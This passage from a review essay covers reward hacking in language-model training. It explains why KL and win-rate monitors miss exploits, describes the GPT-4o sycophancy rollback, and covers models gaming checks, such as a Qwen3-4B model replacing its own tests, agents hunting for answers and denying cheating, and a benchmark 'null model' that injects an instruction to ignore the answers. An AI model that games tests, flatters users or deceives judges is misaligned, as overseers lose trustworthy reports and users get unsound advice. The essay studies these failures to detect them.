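The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Coste and colleagues tested whether an ensemble could recover the preferences of the gold model that had labeled its data, so any bias in the gold model counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the outputs with human-labeled data and with a judge from outside the experiment, so they could see habits that all the reward models scored highly. Much of the later work reviewed in *UMM-RM* (2025) reduces the computing resources that ensembles need, for instance by giving one shared network several scoring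 heads, but models that share a network are likely to share its errors.

### Gold curves without a peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n and some related methods, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore improve throughout, improve and then decline as Gao and colleagues measured, decline throughout, or decline and then improve.

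Wahi (2026) uses this result in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* to argue that an imperfect proxy need not produce any particular one of these shapes. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same large amount still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. The outcome depends on which answers the proxy overrates and how common they are at the start.

Wahi illustrates this with a model that has five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31. Proxy A overrates two poor outputs that the model rarely produces at first. Proxy B overrates a worthless output that the model already produces half the time. The table gives the average true quality after best-of-n sampling, calculated from Wahi's probabilities.

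| Answers sampled | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The gold score peaks at eight answers with proxy A but falls from the first step with proxy B, so a team that waited for a peak before suspecting an exploit would never suspect one with proxy B. An exploit can also raise the proxy reward without changing quality, in which case the gold curve is flat.

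The method can also change the shape. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a version of best-of-n that limits how far the chosen answers stray from the reference model and proves that its performance keeps improving as n grows.

### What a stock phrase costs in KL

Teams without a gold model usually still have the KL curve. An exploit adds less to KL divergence when the reference model already behaved that way often.

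Suppose a phrase appears in a share q of the reference model's outputs and a share p of the policy's. Sorting all outputs into those with the phrase and those without it splits the divergence into parts:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + p · KL(with) + (1 − p) · KL(without)

KL(with) is the divergence between the two models' distributions over outputs that contain the phrase, and KL(without) is the same for the rest. Neither can be negative, so the sum of the first two terms is the smallest total divergence that a change in the phrase's frequency can produce. The total equals that minimum if the policy changes only how often it uses the phrase.

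For a phrase that goes from 5% to 95% of outputs, the minimum KL divergence is 0.95 ln 19 − 0.05 ln 19, or about 2.65 nats. The two main summarization models of 2020 had drifted 14 and 18 nats, so either could have picked up several such phrases without its total looking unusual. A small error in the proxy reward can also outweigh the KL penalty. With β at 0.05, the penalty for the phrase is about 0.13 in average reward, so adopting it improves the training objective once the proxy overrates answers with the phrase by 0.15.

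Producing text that the reference model would almost never write adds far more KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token strings that a reward model would score highly, and calculated how much KL divergence a policy would add by producing the highest-scoring string in 1% of its answers.

| Change in the policy's outputs | Minimum KL (nats) |
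|---|---|
| A trick goes from one in a million outputs to 5% | 0.49 |
| Lists go from 8% of outputs to 50% | 0.61 |
| A stock phrase goes from 5% to 95% | 2.65 |
| The string found by Kwa and colleagues goes from almost never to 1% | 13.35 |

The second row uses the frequencies that Eisenstein and colleagues reported for lists, assuming that their policy also started at 8%. A change that a reader would notice within ten answers adds less than a twentieth as much to the KL divergence as a burst of gibberish in one answer out of a hundred. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that a policy can adopt flattery with very little effect on the total KL divergence.

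Kwa and colleagues also proved a more general result about reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not very rare. With such a reward model, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero while being no more useful than the reference model. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, and the string in the table would have raised average reward by only about 0.03. The theorem is therefore more relevant to future reward models than to those two.

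### Distance without direction

The KL divergence would be 2.65 nats whether the phrase were a useful warning about side effects or praise for the user. Wahi gives a small example in which the policy that moves less is the one exploiting the proxy's error. A reference model picks equally among three worthless outputs, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One policy moves 0.280 nats by favoring the first output, and its average proxy score falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another moves only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as far, by favoring the second output, and its score rises to 0.40.

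A small enough KL guarantees that the average gap between proxy and true reward grows only slightly. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, the gap can grow by at most M√(KL/2). With M = 1, keeping that growth below 0.1 requires a KL below 0.02 nats. At 2.65 nats the formula gives a limit of 1.15, which adds no information because errors within a range of width 1 can't increase the gap by more than 1.

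Experiments with another constraint also suggest that distance is a poor guide to where a reward model can be trusted. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the usual KL penalty with a method that restricts the policy to the kinds of answers the reward model was trained on. Policies trained with the KL penalty overoptimized, while those trained with the other method did not, even at larger distances.

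The KL penalty has another weakness when automatic checks supply the reward. Under the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty, two answers with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies this to honest answers and exploits that pass the same check. On any one prompt, optimizing this objective doesn't change the proportion of exploits among accepted answers, whatever the size of the penalty.

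Exploits can still become a larger share of accepted answers across all prompts, even if their share on each prompt stays the same. For example, a reference model might pass one prompt 90% of the time, always honestly, and another 10% of the time, always by an exploit. Exploits would then make up 10% of all accepted answers. As optimization pushes both pass rates toward 100%, that share would approach 50%.

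### What a jump in KL can reveal

KL is most useful for catching a policy that has started writing text the reference model would almost never produce, like the overoptimized summarizer at 250 nats. Some growth in KL is normal during training. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A sudden departure from the run's own trend is more informative than a high KL value.

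As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a KL divergence of 3 to 10 nats as healthy, a slow rise as fine, and a sudden spike as a sign of trouble. It lists possible causes of a spike, including a learning rate that is too high, reward hacking, and collapse onto a single template. The range is only a rough guide, since the successful summarization models of 2020 were above it and a model can use a stock phrase in 95% of its outputs while staying below it.

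KL spikes also occur in healthy runs. *EP-GRPO* (2026), which describes a training method for reasoning models, reports occasional spikes when the model encountered unusual or especially hard reasoning patterns. The divergence did not keep growing afterward, and average reward was higher than with the standard method. A team can use a spike to choose which outputs to read, but has to read them to find out what caused it.

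Ordinary drift can hide an exploit from KL divergence. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates a policy that produces a new kind of output 5% of the time while the rest of its behavior shifts harmlessly. When the harmless shift was small, the new behavior raised KL from 0.043 to 0.745 nats, about seventeenfold. When the shift was large, it raised KL from 2.00 to 2.62, or 31%. The researchers could detect the second increase because they could run the same policy without the exploit. Real training has no such comparison, so 2.62 nats looks normal.

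The simulation measured KL in the usual direction, averaging over the policy's outputs. When KL was averaged over the reference model's outputs instead, the new behavior raised it by only 3% under the large shift, because the reference model almost never produces that behavior.

KL estimates from different projects may not be comparable either. Coste and colleagues found the plain average of log ratios too noisy, and sometimes negative, so they averaged half the square of each log ratio instead. Applied to whole outputs, their formula gives 4.33 nats for the stock phrase, while the definition of KL gives 2.65.

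Some developers, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have stopped using the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). Training without the penalty doesn't require the reference model, so a team that still wants the KL curve must run that model separately.

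Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing the gradient norm, the size of the change that each training step calls for, instead of using a KL penalty. In one of their runs, a small model learned to fool an LLM judge on school mathematics problems even though the judge had the correct answers. The gradient norm rose as true accuracy collapsed, and penalizing large gradients prevented the collapse. However, a rising norm does not necessarily indicate an exploit, since *EP-GRPO* reports larger gradient norms, with sharp spikes, in runs that were going well.

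In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to capture the direction of a model's change, which KL divergence omits. They tracked the main directions in which training changed the model's parameters and found that these shifted much more in runs that ended in reward hacking than in clean runs. Confining updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the exploits on mathematics problems, but someone must first establish that the reference training was clean.

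## Why did win rates and user ratings miss padding and flattery?

If a judge shares the bias that training has exploited, the exploit counts as a win. The formula that Stiennon and colleagues used to turn score differences into win rates, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), shows how much this can matter. The difference d between two answers, as the judge sees it, has two parts:

d = difference in quality + effect of the judge's bias

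Suppose a policy has learned to pad its answers. The padding lowers their quality by 0.3, but the judge's bias toward long answers adds 0.8, so the judge rates them 0.5 higher than unpadded answers. An unbiased judge would prefer the padded answers 43% of the time, but this judge prefers them 62% of the time. Collecting more votes would make the 62% estimate more precise without moving it toward 43%. The labelers who preferred copied summaries in 2019 raised the copying model's win rate in the same way.

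### Longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from longer answers. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). They then grouped the answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, average reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

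Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything about an answer except its length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer earned the full reward of 1 if it matched the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models then compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts.

| Preference data | Average length before and after standard RLHF (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, standard RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
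|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Win rates alone could not show which policies had learned from preferences and which from a token count. But the judges did not favor answers for length alone. The length-only policy for WebGPT averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the standard policy's answers. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the length-only policy from padding with repetition and so pushed it toward more descriptive answers. Some of its wins may therefore have been deserved, even though its reward did not measure quality.

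The human labels were only slightly biased toward longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched WebGPT's labels 55.7% of the time. The reward model trained on those labels matched them only 61.5% of the time, but its scores for different answers to the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. It had apparently learned little besides a preference for length, the easiest pattern in the data.

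Shorter answers could also win. On Stack, the researchers removed preference pairs until longer answers no longer had an advantage in the data. The resulting policy beat the standard policy 57% of the time, with answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257. The same filtering made the policy worse on RLCD.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of formatting separately from content. For each feature, such as bold text, they took 200 answers that contained it and removed only that feature. They then asked several judges and reward models to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. The table shows how often three of these judges and reward models preferred the version with the feature.

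| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | FsfairX reward model | OffsetBias reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 68.5% | 84% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 15% | 28% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 59.5% | 30.5% |

A team that trained against FsfairX and measured win rates with GPT-4 Turbo would see extra bold text as an improvement, because both models rate it higher. The team might notice a change in emojis, because the two models rate them differently. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias, and its preference for lists was stronger than the original's.

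People also favored answers with bold text, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The answers differed in content as well as format, so these gaps don't measure the effect of bold text alone.

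Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 72,000 preference pairs after removing every answer that contained a list, and the model preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs favoring lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

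Training a policy against these reward models amplified the habits further. Bold text and lists became more common even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. Methods that repeatedly generated and scored new answers amplified the bias more than a single round of training on a fixed set did, because they gave the policy more chances to find what the reward model scored highly.

### Correcting win rates for length

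AlpacaEval's developers responded with the length-controlled win rate, which assumes answers of equal length. To calculate it, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to the LLM judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(model + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction)

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability. The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the middle term, φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and the tanh function makes each increase in length count for less than the one before. The last term adjusts for how hard each prompt is. After fitting the regression, the program sets the middle term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities.

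Suppose a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is 0.8, and the other two terms add up to −0.2. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, so the ordinary win rate is 60%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to 45%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

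| Model | Ordinary win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |

The correction removed most of the swing for the first two models, but Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 could still gain about 12 points when asked for detail. Some of that gain may be real, since a detailed answer can be more useful. The correction also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

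Later work found other ways to change the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a model to obey length limits, then changed only the requested length. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

Judges also differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five LLM judges on pairs in which one answer contained added filler. Three judges favored the longer answer, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one, with 88% to 100% accuracy. A team that assumes its judge favors longer answers could therefore correct for a bias the judge doesn't have.

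### A constant answer that beat real models

A length correction can even help a short exploit. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built "null models" that return the same text whatever the prompt. They first tried persuasive texts, such as a claim to have met the criteria for accuracy and relevance. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, these texts had win rates below 1%, so simple self-praise did not work.

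Their next text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above, followed by a new prompt, "Output nothing", and two empty answers. The judge apparently compared these instead of the real ones. Since they were identical, it tended to pick the first, which the researchers had labeled as their own. They designed the text to win in the opposite order too, then used an automatic search to find a string of nonsense that made it more effective.

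The final version had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. Its win rate was 76.9% before the length correction, which added almost ten points. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 prompts, compared with a best verified score of 82.6. On MT-Bench, which has 80 prompts, it scored 9.55 out of 10, compared with 8.96.

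People designed this attack against one judge from 2023, and no policy discovered it in training, so it is weak evidence about how often training produces such exploits. But it shows that a model can lead three benchmarks without answering a single question, a failure that anyone who opened one of its outputs would have noticed.

### What style control leaves unsettled

According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the human-vote leaderboard that began as Chatbot Arena now adjusts for length, headers, list items and bold text. Arena.ai, which runs the leaderboard, has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

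Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested this kind of correction on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. They adjusted for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure together. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival still had 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into a win rate of about 53%. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%.

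Bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when users voted after a single prompt, but by only 3.1% when they had continued the conversation. Users chose whether to continue, so this difference doesn't show that reading for longer makes people less susceptible to formatting.

The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. It isn't clear that the new ranking was better. The original ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure based on benchmarks, and the fully adjusted one at 0.64. Adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues compared, though each difference could be due to chance.

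One explanation is that stronger models also organize their answers better, in which case the correction removes some real quality along with the bias. To settle the question, researchers would need to show people the same content in different formats, as Zhang and colleagues did with automatic judges. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

A program can easily count tokens and bold phrases, but flattery is harder to measure, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it in April 2025.

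### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of sound advice. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

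Thumbs-down ratings often identify a real failure. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that thumbs-up ratings are harder to interpret because it's unclear who regularly gives them and why. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. A third-party rater has less reason to enjoy praise for the prompt writer's idea.

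Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, including those for behavior. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. According to four employees cited in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), users were also more likely to return to this version daily.

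The new reward and the A/B test both relied on users' approval of answers to their own prompts, so the test was not an independent check on the reward. Flattery that earned a higher reward in training could also help the model win the test. If ChatGPT calls a user's business idea brilliant, the user can't tell from that reply whether it says the same about every idea.

The remaining check was hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back the update, and launched it because users had responded well.

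Users outside the test soon complained about the flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the testers noticed

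OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of this update. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The testers therefore noticed that something had changed, but did not establish what the problem was, how common it was or how much harm it could do.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave a more specific warning that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees told them that the team had opened a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy.

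The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a team can discuss a problem internally without recording it in a formal review. But they differ on whether the decision-makers could have known what was wrong. OpenAI published its account within a week of the rollback and had a reputation to protect. The Times account came seven months later and relies partly on anonymous employees. Neither includes the testers' original notes.

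Signs of a problem had also appeared earlier in individual conversations. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails came before the April update, which suggests that the problem had already begun.

### Should the warning have stopped the launch?

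OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and concluded that the testers had noticed something its other measurements missed. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The strongest reason for this view is that the testers were the only check that did not depend on users' approval or on someone having anticipated the problem. The other checks could all miss the same problem, so their favorable results didn't outweigh what the testers observed.

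Lambert is more sympathetic to the decision. He estimates OpenAI had hundreds of signals to consider, and notes that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down. Testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. If a company blocked every update that felt strange to someone, it would also block many good ones.

A hypothetical example shows how useful a vague warning can be. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers say that 80% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones feel off. If testers say an update feels off, the chance that it has a serious flaw is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%. Canceling every such update would discard more than three sound ones for each flawed one. But the risk has more than doubled, which is a good reason to spend a few days finding out what the testers noticed. OpenAI has not published the rates needed for a real calculation.

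OpenAI could have run a simple follow-up test by giving the old and new versions the same mixture of good and bad ideas and counting how often each praised the bad ones. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior already discouraged it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a short delay would have been minor compared with the risk.

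A vague warning was therefore enough to justify delaying the update, though not cancelling it. If the Times account is right, the case for launching was even weaker, because the testers had already identified what to measure.

However, a test might not have settled the matter. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler (sjadler, 2025), who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asked what the tests would have shown and whether the rollback had solved the problem.

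Hill and Valentino-DeVries give some reason to think that the late-March version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had both made ChatGPT too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test between two such versions shows which one users prefer, but not whether both flatter them too much.

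### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

Once developers have named a problem, they can measure how common it is. Anthropic later used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, the company reported finding it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

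Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than its earlier models and challenged delusional thinking more often. But the problem had not gone away. In October 2026, the Hungarian technology article *Egy korszak véget ér* (PCWPlus) described continuing efforts to make ChatGPT disagree with users when warranted.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has used its promised power to block a launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and describe new tests and safeguards, but no launch that the company stopped because testers objected. Such a decision might never become public. Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end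 of the year.

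## What did reading transcripts find when the reward came from automatic checks?

A program can grade code by running it against tests, and mathematics by comparing the final answer with the correct one, so flattery and padding no longer help. But the program will also pass a model that tampers with the tests or finds the answer somewhere instead of solving the problem.

### Two ways to pass

A pass rate is the sum of two shares:

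pass rate = share solved + share gamed

A batch in which the model solves 40% of the problems has the same pass rate as one in which it solves 10% and games the check on another 30%. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, using a reward with two parts:

- 0.5 if the code compiles
- 3 if it passes the full tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposes

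A real solution and one that games the check both receive a reward of 3.5. If all the code compiles, the average reward is 1.7 in both batches above.

The training method can also favor exploits on the hardest problems. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for such tasks, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose 15 of 16 answers fail and score 0.5 each, while one exploits the check and scores 3.5. The exploit is then 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If three of the other answers had solved the problem legitimately, the exploit would be only 1.7 standard deviations above. This may be why models in the SimHack experiments started using exploits sooner when they trained on easy problems before hard ones.

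### A model that replaced its own tests

*Steering RL Training*, by a team advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, describes an open environment in which a small model learns to cheat without encouragement. The team trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. A testing function decided whether each answer passed. The prompt mentioned this function, and a deliberate flaw let an answer replace the function with its own version. The team did not tell the model about the flaw.

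Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers in each training step, that is about one such answer every four steps. Within 80 to 100 steps, answers that passed only the model's own tests outnumbered correct ones in every observed run. After 200 steps, answers that passed only those tests made up 79% of outputs on the evaluation problems. Another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Models trained without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time.

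The flawed check accepts the 79% along with the real solutions, so the measured pass rate on the evaluation problems would be at least 79%, although the model solved at most 21% of them. Toward the end of some runs, the model also shifted from solving the problem and replacing the tests to only replacing the tests. Since both kinds of answer can earn full reward, the reward curve could stay level while the model was losing the ability it was supposed to learn.

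The code showed that some of the model's replacement functions checked nothing, and others printed results without comparing them with anything. Some tested only the simple examples in the problem statement, or contained incorrect expected results that matched the model's own incorrect solution. The model also often added comments that made the replacement look innocent.

The model might have misunderstood what the testing function was for. To check, the team tried a prompt explaining that the function raises an error whenever a test fails. The model still cheated, but in about 21% of its answers instead of 79%. Confusion may have played some part, but the team ran this version only once, and its results often varied between runs.

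The 79% figure came from a program, not from reading. The program could count the cases because the team had planted the loophole and kept a full set of tests that the model could not touch. Developers who don't know about a loophole may have only the pass rate to go on until someone reads an answer and notices an unexpected testing function in it. After that, an LLM judge can do much of the searching, and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that adding held-out tests to an LLM judge helped little.

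Held-out tests also accept the 14% of answers that solved the problem and replaced the tests. *Steering RL Training* lists these answers separately. In the SimHack study, Deng and colleagues count such an answer as an exploit if its replacement tests are rigged. Depending on the definition, the same model's cheating rate could be 79% or as much as 93%. These answers can affect later training. When the team removed every confirmed exploit from the training data, correct answers that replaced the tests became more common, and the exploit gradually rose to 0.9% of outputs.

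Readers can't always tell from the code alone whether a model cheated. In a second SimHack environment, models could see a few example tests, and passing those was enough for full reward. One answer, to a problem about coloring a grid, returned stored results for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Another problem asked for the sum of the input's prime factors, and the answer returned the input itself. That is correct for prime numbers, so it could be a poor guess or a deliberate shortcut. Among answers that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong programs were at first much more common than obvious hard-coding, but hard-coding eventually overtook them.

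### Searching for the answer

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports an exploit that nobody had planted. Gui was building programming tasks from real software projects, wanted tasks at the edge of models' ability, and therefore looked for high variance in reward, which means that a model passes on some attempts and fails on others. The transcripts showed the expected reasoning errors, but they also showed models repeatedly searching the project's stored history for the fix that its human developers had later written. The variance could not have revealed this, because a model that passes half its attempts produces the same variance whether it works out the fix or finds it in the history.

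Gui then built an environment with no internet access and no trace of the later fixes, and tested nine models on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The searches could not raise any model's score because there was nothing to find, and they are visible only in the transcripts.

Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment covered only finished models, not their training. Some of the searches also have ordinary uses in programming, although Gui excluded routine browsing of a project's history from the count.

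Such searches can inflate a benchmark score considerably when answers are available. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 transcripts of 22 models attempting 23 hacking challenges under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowers the rate to 26.1%. Earlier audits had reported cheating in 3.4% of successful transcripts and in 0.3% of logs.

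Forbidding the models to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, but the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system. Four models cheated more when told not to. A developer who checked transcripts only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

Asking models whether they cheated is a poor substitute for reading their transcripts. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models in a test by the AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

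### Four confirmed cases in 4,352 trajectories

The Accio Team found almost no cheating in a much larger audit, reported in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026). The paper is about Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter model for long office tasks. The team examined complete trajectories, which record everything an agent reads, writes and does during a run.

The audit has three stages. Automatic detectors first look for signs of tampering and for oddities such as a high reward after very little work. A reviewer then assesses each trajectory in the context of its task, and a second reviewer independently examines every possible exploit the first one found. Finally, the team checks the most serious judgments against the raw sequence of tool calls and the grader's evidence. Confirmed cases help improve the detectors for the next audit.

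The team confirms a case only if it can show that a specific action caused the manipulation of the evaluation. If evidence is missing, the case stays "unknown" and goes to a person, which suggests that models do much of the earlier reviewing.

In the latest audit, four of 4,352 trajectories met this standard, all from repeated attempts at the same task. The Accio Team concludes that cheating arose mainly from defects in tasks and graders, not from strategic deception by the model. The concentration in one task fits that explanation, but it also makes the four cases little more than one discovery. Four is a minimum because the count excludes unresolved cases. Gui's definition, which includes unsuccessful searches, might have produced a larger count.

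Four in 4,352 is about 0.09%, so someone who read 100 trajectories at random would probably find none. Qwen3-4B cheated at the same rate before training raised it to 79%. The two environments are very different, but the comparison shows why a low rate is little reassurance if training continues with the loophole open.

The Accio Team also found faults in the tasks. Some required work the agent could not do, such as interpreting images without a working image service, and the grader rewarded it for making up plausible answers. In others, the agent could find the answers in public datasets or in grading files that were available too early. The team now adds the grading files only after the agent has finished.

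Developers who use pass rates to choose training tasks can end up selecting tasks that reward exploits. The team gives the example of a task that requires a broken tool. If one of 16 attempts passes by reading the underlying database directly, the task appears difficult but solvable, which is what developers want in a training task. Training on it then reinforces the exploit.

A change in behavior without a change in reward doesn't necessarily indicate cheating. In one of the team's runs, the reward stayed level for a long time while the model's use of several tools at once varied widely. The reward began to rise only after this behavior became more stable. The team therefore tracks behavior alongside the reward and treats such changes as a reason to inspect the run, but not to intervene automatically.

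### A collapse that an answer key exposed

In another case, a simple independent measurement was enough to expose the problem. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that ignored whether the answers were correct. A program counted citations, legal jargon and words, compared each count with its average before training, and combined them:

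reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × jargon + 0.3 × length

The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. "Wrong" includes giving no answer in the required form.

| Result on 320 held-out questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 160 | 23 |
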